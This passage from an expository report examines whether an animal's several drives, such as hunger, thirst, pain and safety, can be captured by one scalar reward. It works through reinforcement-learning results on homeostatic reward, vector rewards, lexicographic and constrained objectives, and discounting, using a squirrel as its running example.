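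The squirrel that judges its day by the scarcer supply fails the fifth axiom. A future with one drink and a future with one nut are each worth 0 alone. If a nut is added before each, the first becomes a balanced day worth 1, while the second is still worth 0. The difference has grown from 0 to 1, but 0 multiplied by any factor γ(t) is still 0. So if the squirrel observes only "ate a nut" or "had a drink", it has a utility function but no Markov reward. If it also observes how much it has already eaten and drunk, a Markov reward exists: a drink gives a reward of 1 whenever nuts are ahead of drinks, and a nut gives a reward of 1 whenever drinks are ahead of nuts. Bowling and colleagues fix another example in the same way, by adding to the state what the agent needs to remember.

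They also distinguish *subjective goals*, where the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, from *objective goals*, where the preferences belong to a designer who sends the agent the reward and may observe more than it does. An observer who only wants to describe a squirrel as a reward maximiser can use an objective goal, with any record of the past they choose to keep. But for the squirrel to learn from the reward, its own body has to supply the information needed to compute it.

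The theorem also doesn't show which reward would help an agent learn. Its preferences don't refer to any environment, so the reward it yields represents what the agent wants wherever it lives. Singh and colleagues instead searched for the reward that makes a particular learner fittest in a particular environment, and their simulated worm-hunting bird did best with a large bonus for novelty.

Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, a trade-off that one number might seem unable to capture. Other researchers have proved that vector rewards can express some goals that no scalar Markov reward can. Bowling and colleagues accept this, but note that each such goal violates at least one of the axioms. A defender of the single reward would therefore ask whether an animal's preferences satisfy the axioms, rather than how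 many drives it has.

### The body as a record

The squirrel needed a record of what it had eaten and drunk, and an animal's body already keeps one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a model of reward on this fact. They represent the animal's internal state as a list of quantities H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as glucose, body temperature and the concentration of the blood. Each quantity has a *set point* h*ᵢ, its ideal level. They define *drive* as the distance of the whole body from its set points:

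D(H) = (Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

In this formula, n and m are fixed numbers that shape how the deficits combine. Their "drive" covers all the animal's needs at once, whereas hunger and thirst, which this report calls drives, appear in the formula as separate deficits. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the distance:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

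With both exponents set to 2, the drive is straight-line distance. Suppose the squirrel is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water. Its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. If it drinks 3 units, its drive falls to 4, a reward of 1. If it eats 3 units first, the deficits are 1 and 3 and the drive is √10, about 3.16. The same drink then lowers the drive to 1, a reward of 2.16.

| Order | First reward | Second reward | Total |
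|---|---|---|---|
| drink 3, then eat 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| eat 3, then drink 3 | 1.84 | 2.16 | 4 |

The totals agree because this is the step-by-step construction again, with minus the drive as the utility. The intermediate values cancel, and only the starting and final states count. Keramati and Gutkin point out a danger in this. An animal that did not discount would see no difference between a safe route to a given internal state and a route that nearly killed it on the way. Discounting removes the problem. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive steps, and γ is below 1, the return works out as

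G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The squirrel can't change D₀, so maximising its reward means keeping its future drives small, with nearer drives counting for more. This removes much of Sutton's contrast between homeostasis and reward maximisation, because the squirrel is rewarded for reducing an error and still has to work out how to do so.

For most of their results about behaviour, Keramati and Gutkin assume that n > m > 1. If m were 1, the deficits would add up independently, and hunger would have no effect on the value of a drink. If n and m were equal, a squirrel with no other need would get the same reward from a sip whether it was slightly thirsty or parched. Under their assumption, a larger dose brings more reward (up to the set point), a deeper deficit makes relief more rewarding, and an unrelated need makes it less rewarding. For the last effect, they cite evidence that calcium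 deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The reward also grows more slowly as the dose increases, so the model predicts that animals will prefer a steady supply of food to a risky one with the same average.

They tested the model against older experiments. In one, animals received a cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned the same anticipatory response. A rule that corrects a deficit only after it appears would not produce this response.

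Another experiment complicates the definition of reward. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and slowed down as its thirst eased. The second group never switched, although the water would have relieved its thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain computes reward from an estimate of the coming relief, based on the taste and feel of what the animal swallows. This would also account for the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contains calories but has none. But the proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable then holds only if the estimate is accurate on average. To model overeating, they had to add a term for very palatable food, and the simulated animal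 settled above its set point.

These simulations show that a single scalar can reproduce several patterns of interaction between needs. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the parameters, and a model with several learning systems might fit the same data.

### When the exchange rate changes

Vamplew and colleagues observe that different motivational systems dominate at different times, depending on context, and that nobody can predict an animal's behaviour without knowing its state and which objectives that state brings to the fore. From this they argue for several objectives. A fixed price for water in nuts would indeed be a poor description of any animal. The homeostatic model makes it possible to check whether a single reward implies a fixed price. The table shows the reward for a very small amount of food or water, per unit, again with both exponents set to 2:

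| Food deficit | Water deficit | Reward per unit of food | Reward per unit of water | Price of water in food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2 |

In the first row, the squirrel would give up three quarters of a unit of food for a unit of water. After a meal, in the second row, it would give up three units. A hot afternoon moves it from the first row to the third, where it would give up two. The exchange rate varies fourfold although the reward function is the same in every row, because the context is now part of the state. A change in the relative value of food and water is therefore not evidence against a scalar reward, provided that the animal's internal state reflects whatever caused the change.

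In the worked example, a meal more than doubled the value of a drink, an interaction that some vector models would not capture. Keramati and Gutkin discuss earlier theories in which the reward for an outcome is a fixed amount multiplied by a weight that rises with deprivation. If each need has its own weight and nothing else connects them, food can become more valuable as hunger grows, but a meal cannot change the value of a drink.

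Vamplew and colleagues also counted the body's several monitors of salt intake as evidence for several objectives. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a 2023 paper, applies the homeostatic model to salt appetite and proposes that a nutrient's reinforcing value should vary with the need for it. An animal with several monitors can still have one reward if the monitors are inputs to a single function.

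A weakness of this reply is that the modeller chooses what to include in the state. Suppose a squirrel came to care less about nuts while its hunger, thirst and everything else measurable stayed the same. Someone determined to save the scalar reward could add "interest in nuts" to the state, and do the same after every surprise, so that nothing the squirrel did would count against the theory. Keramati and Gutkin's version is less open to this objection because it names its variables in advance and makes predictions that could fail. It predicts that a large enough meal should be punishing, because it overshoots the set point, and that an animal offered one outcome that relieves a deficit and another that worsens it should take the relief first. If animals did otherwise, the model would be wrong, even if some other scalar reward could still explain their behaviour.

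The static prices in the table leave out one difference between drives, which is how quickly each demands a response.

### Which problem is the general one?

Both sides claim to have the general theory. Silver and colleagues call methods for several objectives specialised, and argue that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, while a method for one reward doesn't handle several.

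Sutton reportedly thinks that no problems require the vector methods. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a 2022 forum post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, he told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". The remark is second-hand and comes from his opponents, but it fits his comment to Hanson that apparent choices between goals are choices between strategies. The mathematical argument for such a view is that a vector reward and a utility function can always be converted into a scalar reward over a larger state, as long as the agent cares about the average utility of its outcomes.

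Suppose the squirrel receives separate rewards for food and water, and what matters is the totals at dusk. Its utility is the number of nuts it has eaten if its water balance is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. If the state includes both running totals, these rewards can be replaced by a single number at each step, the change in utility. Two drinks give a reward of 0 each, since the squirrel has eaten no nuts yet. Two nuts then give 1 each. A hot climb uses up a unit of water, which takes the balance below the threshold and gives a reward of −2. Another drink gives 2. The rewards add up to 2, the utility of the day.

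In the forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a version of this conversion in which the reward is zero until the end of the task, because the total on an objective may reach its threshold and later fall below it again. They object that such a sparse signal makes learning slow. Rewarding the change in utility at each step answers part of this objection, since the squirrel in the example gets feedback all day, but it still learns nothing about the importance of water from its first two drinks.

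They also object that the state has to grow. On a grid of 36 squares, a squirrel that tracks up to 20 nuts and 20 drinks has 36 × 21 × 21 = 15,876 states instead of 36. But an agent with a vector reward faces the same growth. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, start from the known result that, when the utility function is non-linear, the best policy for a multi-objective agent depends on its past rewards as well as its surroundings. They conclude that the agent must keep receiving rewards after training so that it can track its accumulated rewards. Hunger and thirst give an animal this kind of information by signalling its deficits for as long as it lives.

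One part of the objection remains, the forum post's question of why an agent that has the separate totals anyway shouldn't learn from them directly. This is a question about design, as was much of the discussion below the post. One commenter asked for a use of several rewards that would not be "an obvious consequence of breaking your reward signal into several channels". Vamplew replied that people would find it hard to specify a scalar reward that covers everything they care about, that an agent would find it hard or perhaps impossible to learn the best trade-off from it, and that the agent could not adapt when values change. The first and third problems would be good reasons for an engineer to keep the rewards separate even if every vector problem had a scalar equivalent.

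The two claims to generality are therefore compatible in one large class of cases. Every scalar problem is a vector problem with one entry, and a vector problem is a scalar problem with a larger state if the utility function is known and the agent maximises the average utility of its outcomes. Two kinds of vector problem lie outside that class. In the first, the agent maximises the utility of its average outcome. According to the forum post, an agent with a ready-made scalar reward can't do this, and such a preference can violate the independence axiom.

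In the second case, nobody has settled the utility function. A list of rewards for food and water then has no single best policy, only a set of defensible compromises, and there is no basis for combining the rewards into one. Engineers can still train a robot on separate rewards for speed and safety and let its owner choose the balance afterwards. A squirrel at a stream with nuts uphill has no owner, so something in its nervous system must choose between climbing and drinking. Whether a single reward can stand in for that mechanism depends on whether its choices across internal states are consistent enough to satisfy the axioms.

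## Which trade-offs cannot be written as one reward?

The simplest way to combine several drives into one reward is linear scalarisation, the weighted sum with fixed weights that Silver and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a squirrel can spend its life among the nut trees (plan A), at the stream (plan B), or going back and forth between them (plan C). The lifetime totals of (food, water) are (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B, and only (4, 4) for C, because the climbing takes up time. The squirrel needs both food and water to survive, so it has to choose C.

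If food has a weight w between 0 and 1, and water has the remaining weight, 1 − w, then A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C always scores 4. The scores of A and B add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and C never comes first.

C is still a sensible compromise. All three plans lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. But on a graph of water against food, C lies below the straight line joining A and B, in a concave part of the front, where it bends inwards. No fixed weights rank such compromises first, and Vamplew and colleagues raised this as an objection to scalar reward.

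The result depends on how much each option yields. If C yielded (6, 6), equal weights would give it 6 against 5 for A and B. A squirrel with a short climb between trees and stream could therefore look as if it were adding up food and water with fixed weights, while a squirrel with the same needs and a longer climb could not.

So far we have shown only that a weighted sum can't rank C first. A single number still can if the squirrel judges each life by whichever it got less of, food or water. C then scores 4, and A and B score 0.

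### One life or the average of many lives

The smaller total is a *non-linear* utility, meaning it is not a weighted sum. With such a utility, scoring each life and then averaging the scores can give a different result from averaging the lives and then scoring the average. In a fourth plan, the squirrel flips a coin at the start of its life and follows A on heads and B on tails.

| Plan | Totals in a life | Average of the smaller total | Average totals | Smaller of the average totals |
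|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | (10, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 0 | (0, 10) | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | (4, 4) | 4 |
| Coin flip | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 0 | (5, 5) | 5 |

G stands for the totals of a life and u for the utility function. The third column is 𝔼[u(G)], or *utility per life*, which researchers call the expected scalarised return. The last column is u(𝔼[G]), or *utility of averages*, which they call the scalarised expected return. The two are always equal when u is a weighted sum. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that they differ when u is non-linear and can then have different best policies, as they do here.

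The right criterion depends on who bears the outcome. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, so utility per life is the right criterion. Utility of averages suits someone who runs a policy many times and pools the results. A honeybee colony is close to this case, since some foragers bring back nectar and others water, and the colony uses both.

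Utility per life can be written as one reward if the state includes the totals so far, because each step can then earn the increase in utility it causes. Under this reward, Plan C earns 4 and the coin flip earns 0 however it lands.

Most reinforcement learners rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the next reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that non-linear utility breaks this equation, because the utility of a whole life does not split into a part for the past and a part for the future. The Markov condition fails here, and adding hunger and thirst to the state restores it, provided that they reflect the totals accumulated so far.

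A third criterion in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) applies the utility to each step's rewards and adds up the results. It fails here because the squirrel never eats and drinks in the same step, so the smaller entry is always 0 and all four plans score 0. The criterion works when the combination of rewards at a single moment is what matters, for instance when some combinations are dangerous.

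Utility of averages is harder to repair. Under any scalar reward, even one that depends on the complete history, half of the squirrels that flip the coin live life A and earn what A is worth, and the other half live life B and earn what B is worth. The coin flip is therefore worth the average of A and B, which cannot be more than both. But under utility of averages, the coin flip scores 5, while A and B each score 0. Enlarging the state does not help, because this preference breaks the independence axiom, under which a squirrel that is indifferent between A and B should also be indifferent between either of them and a coin flip over the two.

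This hardly matters for a single animal, because each squirrel lives one life rather than the average of many, and one that flips the coin dies of thirst or hunger. It can matter for a lineage. The growth of the mixed lineage of cautious and bold squirrels was a non-linear function of its members' average success, so no single reward shared by all its members could give the mixture a higher score than both pure types.

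### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when one Markov reward can replace several. Their agent receives k rewards, and each policy π has an expected return on each of them, J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π). An *objective* is any rule that ranks all policies by their k expected returns. The problem is *scalarisable* if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking with the same states, actions, environment and discount factor.

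Their first theorem is that if a problem is scalarisable, then a weighted sum of the original rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ, will do the job. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. For each policy, count how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return on any Markov reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so it is a linear function of the counts.
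2. Suppose that one reward with expected return J reproduces the objective. The objective depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ, so two policies that agree on all of these must also agree on J.
3. The counts that policies can produce fill a region without gaps, so the second step extends to every point in the surrounding space. A linear function that cannot change unless J₁, …, Jₖ change must be a weighted sum of them.

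Skalse and Abate compare this with a theorem about groups that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In the new theorem, the separate rewards take the place of the members.

They then give four objectives that no single reward can express. The table applies each objective to the squirrel's four plans, treating each plan as a policy with the average totals worked out above.

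| Objective | Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | Compare water, and compare food only if water is equal | B, coin flip, C, A |
| MaxMin | Compare the smaller of the two averages | Coin flip, C, then A and B tied |
| MaxSat | Count how many averages reach 3 | Coin flip and C tied, then A and B tied |
| ConSat | Get average water up to 3, then maximise food | Coin flip, C, B, A |

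MaxMin, MaxSat and ConSat rank the coin flip above both of the plans it mixes. This breaks independence, so no single reward can reproduce these objectives, even with unlimited memory. LexMax ranks the coin flip between B and A, but a single reward cannot reproduce it either, for a different reason. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces any of the four except in degenerate cases. One such case is MaxMin when the same reward is the smallest under every policy, so that only that reward matters.

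Their intuition for MaxMin is that the agent may have to remember which reward it has received more of. Since only averages count, an agent that chose at random would do as well. But a Markov reward cannot single out random behaviour either. They point out, for example, that no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy.

The theorem concerns the complete ranking of policies. If we only need one particular policy to rank highest, a suitable reward always exists, as long as that policy is deterministic and does not change over time. The reward is 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action. Skalse and Abate do not use this standard because learners in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so a reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly.

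That reason is good for an engineer but weaker for someone who wants to describe an animal, because we can observe what a squirrel does but not how it would rank every life open to it. Yet a reward that makes the squirrel's behaviour optimal describes it poorly, because we could find one for any squirrel with fixed habits, and we could not use it to predict what the squirrel would do on a different hillside.

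Skalse and Abate's second theorem is about risk. Suppose a squirrel prefers 5 nuts for certain to an even chance of 11 nuts or none. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but if utility is the square root of the number of nuts, the certain option scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. They proved that no new Markov reward can give every trajectory a return equal to such a function of its old return, if γ is at least 0.5 and the reward has to work for every sequence of steps. This is because two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories alike have returns that differ only by a shift and a rescaling. They allow an exception for some tree-shaped environments, where the final state shows which path the agent took. Silver and colleagues included risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent, which is right only if the state includes enough of the past.

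Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that wants a high average return with little variance. It receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the number it did not receive, which requires remembering the first. They trace the problem to their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and fix it by enlarging the state. The larger state makes the right behaviour optimal, but it may not capture all the agent's preferences, because a dislike of variance can also violate the independence axiom. For example, an agent may prefer a certain 10 to a certain 0, yet rank an even chance of 10 or 0 below the certain 0 because the even chance has a variance of 25.

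### A drive that always comes first

Lexicographic preferences, the rule behind LexMax, work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can represent them on a continuum. Suppose a squirrel has a safety level s, which can be any number between 0 and 1, and either one nut or none, and that it always puts safety first. Suppose also that some function u represents these preferences.

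1. At each level of safety, a nut is better than no nut, so u(s, nut) is greater than u(s, none). There is a gap between the two numbers.
2. If t is safer than s, then t without a nut is better than s with one. The gap for t therefore lies entirely above the gap for s, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of safety has a fraction of its own.
4. We can put all the fractions in a list, one after another, but no list contains all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are not enough fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

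This is a failure of the single number itself. The argument does not mention time or memory, so enlarging the state would not help.

The squirrel's preferences violate the continuity axiom. Suppose it ranks a safe day with a nut first, a safe day without one second, and a day when a hawk catches it last. If a gamble between the best day and the worst carries any chance of the hawk, however small, the squirrel prefers the middle day. If that chance is zero, it prefers the gamble. Continuity requires some probability at which the squirrel is indifferent between the two, and here there is none.

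The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what remains when continuity goes. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have an expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers that the agent compares in dictionary order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended this result to agents that act over time. They add a *memorylessness* axiom, which allows an event to end the sequence but otherwise does not let it change the agent's preferences about what follows. The utility of an event e followed by a future τ is then

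u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

This has the same form as an ordinary discounted return, except that r(e) is a list of numbers and Γ(e) is a matrix. The matrix has zeros above its diagonal, so a lower priority cannot affect a higher one.

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple case in which two numbers are enough. One outcome is disastrous, and any gamble that risks it, however slightly, is worse than every gamble that does not. The disaster has a utility of (−1, 0) and a safe outcome has a utility of (0, x), where x is an ordinary utility, so the first number for a gamble is minus its probability of disaster.

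Suppose the squirrel eats a nut worth 5 and then crosses a field where a hawk has a one-in-ten chance of catching it. This route has utility (−0.1, 4.5). The nut counts for 4.5 because a life that ends in disaster counts only as a disaster, whatever the squirrel ate beforehand. A longer route with no hawks and no nut has utility (0, 0), which is better.

An agent of this kind otherwise behaves much like an ordinary reward maximiser. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, if its discounts are below 1, it has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs no memory or randomness. This departure from scalar reward changes the theory less than the others discussed here.

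Defenders of a single reward can reply that a large enough weight gives the same ranking as strict priority whenever the agent can distinguish only finitely many options. Suppose that hawk risk comes in steps of one in a hundred and that no day yields more than 10 nuts. If being caught counts as a loss of 1,001 nuts, each step of risk lowers the expected reward by 10.01 nuts, which is more than any day's food can make up for. But if the squirrel could distinguish risks of one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed ten million nuts, and no finite penalty works for every degree of precision.

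The proof that no scalar reward can express LexMax holds even with few states, because a squirrel can take a risky path with any probability, which gives a continuum of policies. In any one finite environment, though, a large enough penalty still makes the right policy optimal. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be sufficient when the environment is known and fixed, and that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice. This seems a strong point for animals, since no nervous system has unlimited precision, and a squirrel that leaves a safe nest to look for nuts has already accepted some extra risk for food.

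### Minimum requirements

A less extreme rule gives one objective priority only until it reaches a minimum. A *constrained* objective maximises one reward while keeping the average of another at or above a minimum, as ConSat does once that minimum is within reach. Suppose a squirrel wants as many nuts as possible, provided that its average water balance is not negative. It can spend a day uphill, which yields 10 nuts and uses 2 units of water, or rest, which yields 1 nut and leaves its water unchanged. Resting is better because the day uphill makes its water balance negative.

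Now a coin flip determines whether the squirrel spends the day at the stream, where it gains 2 units of water and no nuts, or carries out its own choice. If it chooses uphill, it averages 5 nuts and a water balance of 0. If it chooses rest, it averages half a nut and a water balance of 1. Both choices meet the rule, so uphill is now better, which reverses the earlier preference and violates independence.

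Continuity fails too. A perfect day, with 10 nuts and no loss of water, ranks above resting, but mixing in any chance of the ordinary uphill day pulls the average balance below zero and ranks the gamble below resting. No mix of the two days therefore ranks equal to resting. Bowling and colleagues found both failures in a similar small example. Shakerinava and colleagues think the loss of independence explains why constrained agents are harder to work with than lexicographic ones. A constrained agent's best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on the starting state.

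Shakerinava and colleagues also compare the methods on a route that could pass through an unsafe area. An agent with a fixed penalty for danger cuts through the area because the path is shorter. An agent with a strict priority on safety goes around it, and so does a constrained agent whose limit on danger is zero. With a higher limit, the constrained agent may also cut through.

A single reward fails in the squirrel's case because the minimum applies to an average. If the squirrel had to meet its minimum in every life, each life would have its own utility, and a single reward could represent this if the state included the running balance. The limits of an animal's body apply to each life, because a squirrel that dies of thirst gains nothing from the water another squirrel drank. A limit on an average makes more sense for an engineer who wants a fleet of taxis to stay within an energy budget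 overall, and no single reward can represent that engineer's ranking of policies.

### Which behaviour is acceptable?

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks of any sort that no Markov reward can express, including tasks that involve no trade-off between quantities. For each of the three kinds of task that the McGill slides list, such as a set of acceptable policies, they proved that some finite environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. Two of the seven authors, Precup and Singh, had also proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

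One of their counterexamples depends on a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose a squirrel is acceptable only if it stays in the valley and would eat if it were on the hilltop. A squirrel that stays in the valley but would drink on the hilltop is unacceptable. Neither ever climbs, so they earn the same return under any reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories that the policies produce. No reward can separate the two squirrels because their histories are the same, not because of the single number, the Markov condition or the axioms. Natural selection could not favour one over the other either in an environment where squirrels never reach the hilltop.

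In the other counterexample, the squirrel visits one place in the morning and another in the evening, and can either eat or drink at each. It should eat once and drink once, in either order. Let the morning rewards be a for eating and b for drinking, and the evening rewards c for eating and d for drinking.

| Day | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | yes | a + d |
| Drink, then eat | yes | b + c |
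| Eat twice | no | a + c |
| Drink twice | no | b + d |

The two acceptable days earn a total of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable days score higher than both unacceptable ones. The same problem arises with the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any reward that makes all four directions optimal also makes every mixture of them optimal.

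If the state includes what the squirrel had in the morning, a single reward works, because the evening reward can go to whichever of food and water it has not had. Without that information the Markov condition fails, and Bowling and colleagues place the violation in their fifth axiom. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, suggests instead that such tasks violate independence. The diagnoses differ because they start from different descriptions of a day. A coin flip between the two acceptable days gives the same averages as a coin flip between the two unacceptable days, since eating and drinking are equally likely at each place. Anyone who judges policies only by these averages must be indifferent between the coin flips, even though each acceptable day is better than each unacceptable one, and this violates independence. The coin flips can be told apart by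 looking at complete days, and then only the Markov condition fails.

Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, using small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These experiments show that the failures also occur outside contrived cases, though a random set of policies is a poor guide to what an animal might want.

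Miura asked how much several rewards would help. He counted a policy as acceptable if its expected return on every reward reaches a minimum, and he solved the two-place problem with two rewards. The discount factor is 0.9, and the minimums are 2 and −8. In either state, the first action earns (0, 0) and the second earns (1, −1). Always taking the second action gives returns of 10 and −10, which miss the second minimum, and never taking it gives 0 and 0, which miss the first. The two acceptable policies meet both minimums. The second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so it sets an upper limit on the same quantity rather than representing another drive.

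Miura proved that several rewards, each with a minimum, can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the rest, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted counts of states and actions as an unacceptable one. The unreachable hilltop fails this condition. One reward with one minimum is enough only if no mixture of the acceptable policies has the same counts as a mixture of the unacceptable ones. The two-place problem fails this stricter condition because its two coin flips are mixtures with the same counts.

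The result for several rewards is weaker than it sounds because it allows as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. For example, an environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies. If 60 of them are unacceptable, the theorem guarantees only that 60 rewards are enough, and each reward could do little more than rule out one policy.

Abel and colleagues also proved that some tasks have a reward that works in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate describe a family of such tasks, which they call *modal* because they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is to always be able to return to the starting point, which for a squirrel could be its nest. A designer could penalize every place on one hillside from which the squirrel couldn't get back to its nest, but those penalties would be in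 the wrong places on another hillside. Genes settle much of a squirrel's reward before it is born, so a reward that suited only one hillside would be of little use to offspring living on another.

A Markov reward fails here because it depends only on the state and action, which do not include the possible escape routes. Skalse and Abate sketch an untested remedy. The agent would separately learn how easily it could get back from each state, and its main reward would depend on that estimate. The agent would still maximise one number, but it would need a second learned value, with its own discount factor, to compute that number.

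## Can drives that work on different time scales share one reward?

An animal's drives also differ in how quickly the animal needs to act on them. For this reason, Vamplew and colleagues argue that pain and hunger "could not be aggregated in a single reward signal". They add that the body has distinct subsystems to support this difference.

Drives can share one reward even when one is more urgent than another. Suppose a squirrel has a thorn in its paw and an empty stomach. It gets a penalty of 10 for each step that the thorn stays in and 0.1 for each step that it stays hungry. Pulling out the thorn takes 1 step and getting to the nuts takes 20. If the squirrel pulls out the thorn first, its total penalty is 10 for pain and 2.1 for hunger. If it eats first, the total is 210 for pain and 2 for hunger. A squirrel that maximizes this reward therefore pulls out the thorn before it eats. If the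 state includes how hungry the squirrel is, the hunger penalty can rise as its reserves run out. Once that penalty exceeded 200 a step, the squirrel would go to the nuts with the thorn still in.

Harm can also build up over different periods. *It's a matter of timescale* describes three employees who divide up three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day does immediate damage, and smaller doses add up over a month or over years. In a simulation, a method based only on the daily dose mostly kept the employees on the tasks that matched their skill. A method based only on each month's total rotated them, and sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The methods used different learning algorithms, which may account for some of the difference. One reward can cover both kinds of harm, though, if the state includes the month's running total.

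Discounting is a harder problem because two drives may differ in how much a reward loses value when it is delayed, regardless of the animal's current needs.

### An agent that keeps putting off work

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 and a day of work gives 0.3. The pleasure of play is mostly in the present, so play has a discount factor of 0.5. Work tomorrow is worth nearly as much as work today, so work has a discount factor of 0.9. For a squirrel, work might be burying nuts and play might be lying in the sun. The agent judges a plan by discounting each kind of reward at its own rate and adding the two totals:

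| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

On the first morning, playing today adds 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 the agent would earn by working. Playing again tomorrow would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 from working, and working is also better on every later day. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on.

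The next morning, play today is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays and plans to start work the day after. It does this every day and ends up always playing, which has the lowest value in the table.

No Markov reward ranks the plans in this order. Under the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, putting the same day of play before two plans can shrink the difference between them but not reverse it. Always working is worth 0.2 less than playing once and then working. With a day of play before each, these plans become the last two rows of the table, and the one that was worth less is worth 0.02 more. The discount for a day of play would have to be −0.1, but under the axiom it must be between 0 and 1.

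A single reward can still describe the agent's behaviour, as it can describe any fixed habit. An observer who watched only that behaviour would find no sign of two discount factors, because the conflict is between the agent's plans and its later choices.

### An impossibility theorem

Pitis proved that the trouble is general. He set out four conditions for combining several objectives into one:

- *Rational preferences.* Each objective, and the combination, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
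- *Dynamic consistency.* If the agent now prefers an action followed by plan X to the same action followed by plan Y, then after taking the action it still prefers X to Y, and the reverse.
- *Indifference.* If two prospects are equally good on every objective, the agent is indifferent between them.
- *Technical conditions.* The method of combination has to work for any set of objectives, and each objective must be able to affect the result.

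Provided that there are three different plans, none of which is a random mixture of the other two, no combination meets all four conditions. The idea of the proof is easy to follow with the factors of 0.9 and 0.5:

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, which Skalse and Abate also drew on, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights at all times.
2. Find two futures that are equally good for play but differ by 1 in their value for work. Mixing plans at random in the right proportions produces such a pair. If work has a weight of w, the futures differ by w in combined value.
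3. Now look at them from one step earlier. The difference in work value has shrunk to 0.9, so the combined difference is 0.9w. Dynamic consistency requires the combined value to shrink by its own discount factor, which must therefore be 0.9.
4. Two futures that are equally good for work but differ for play show in the same way that the combined discount factor is 0.5. It cannot be both.

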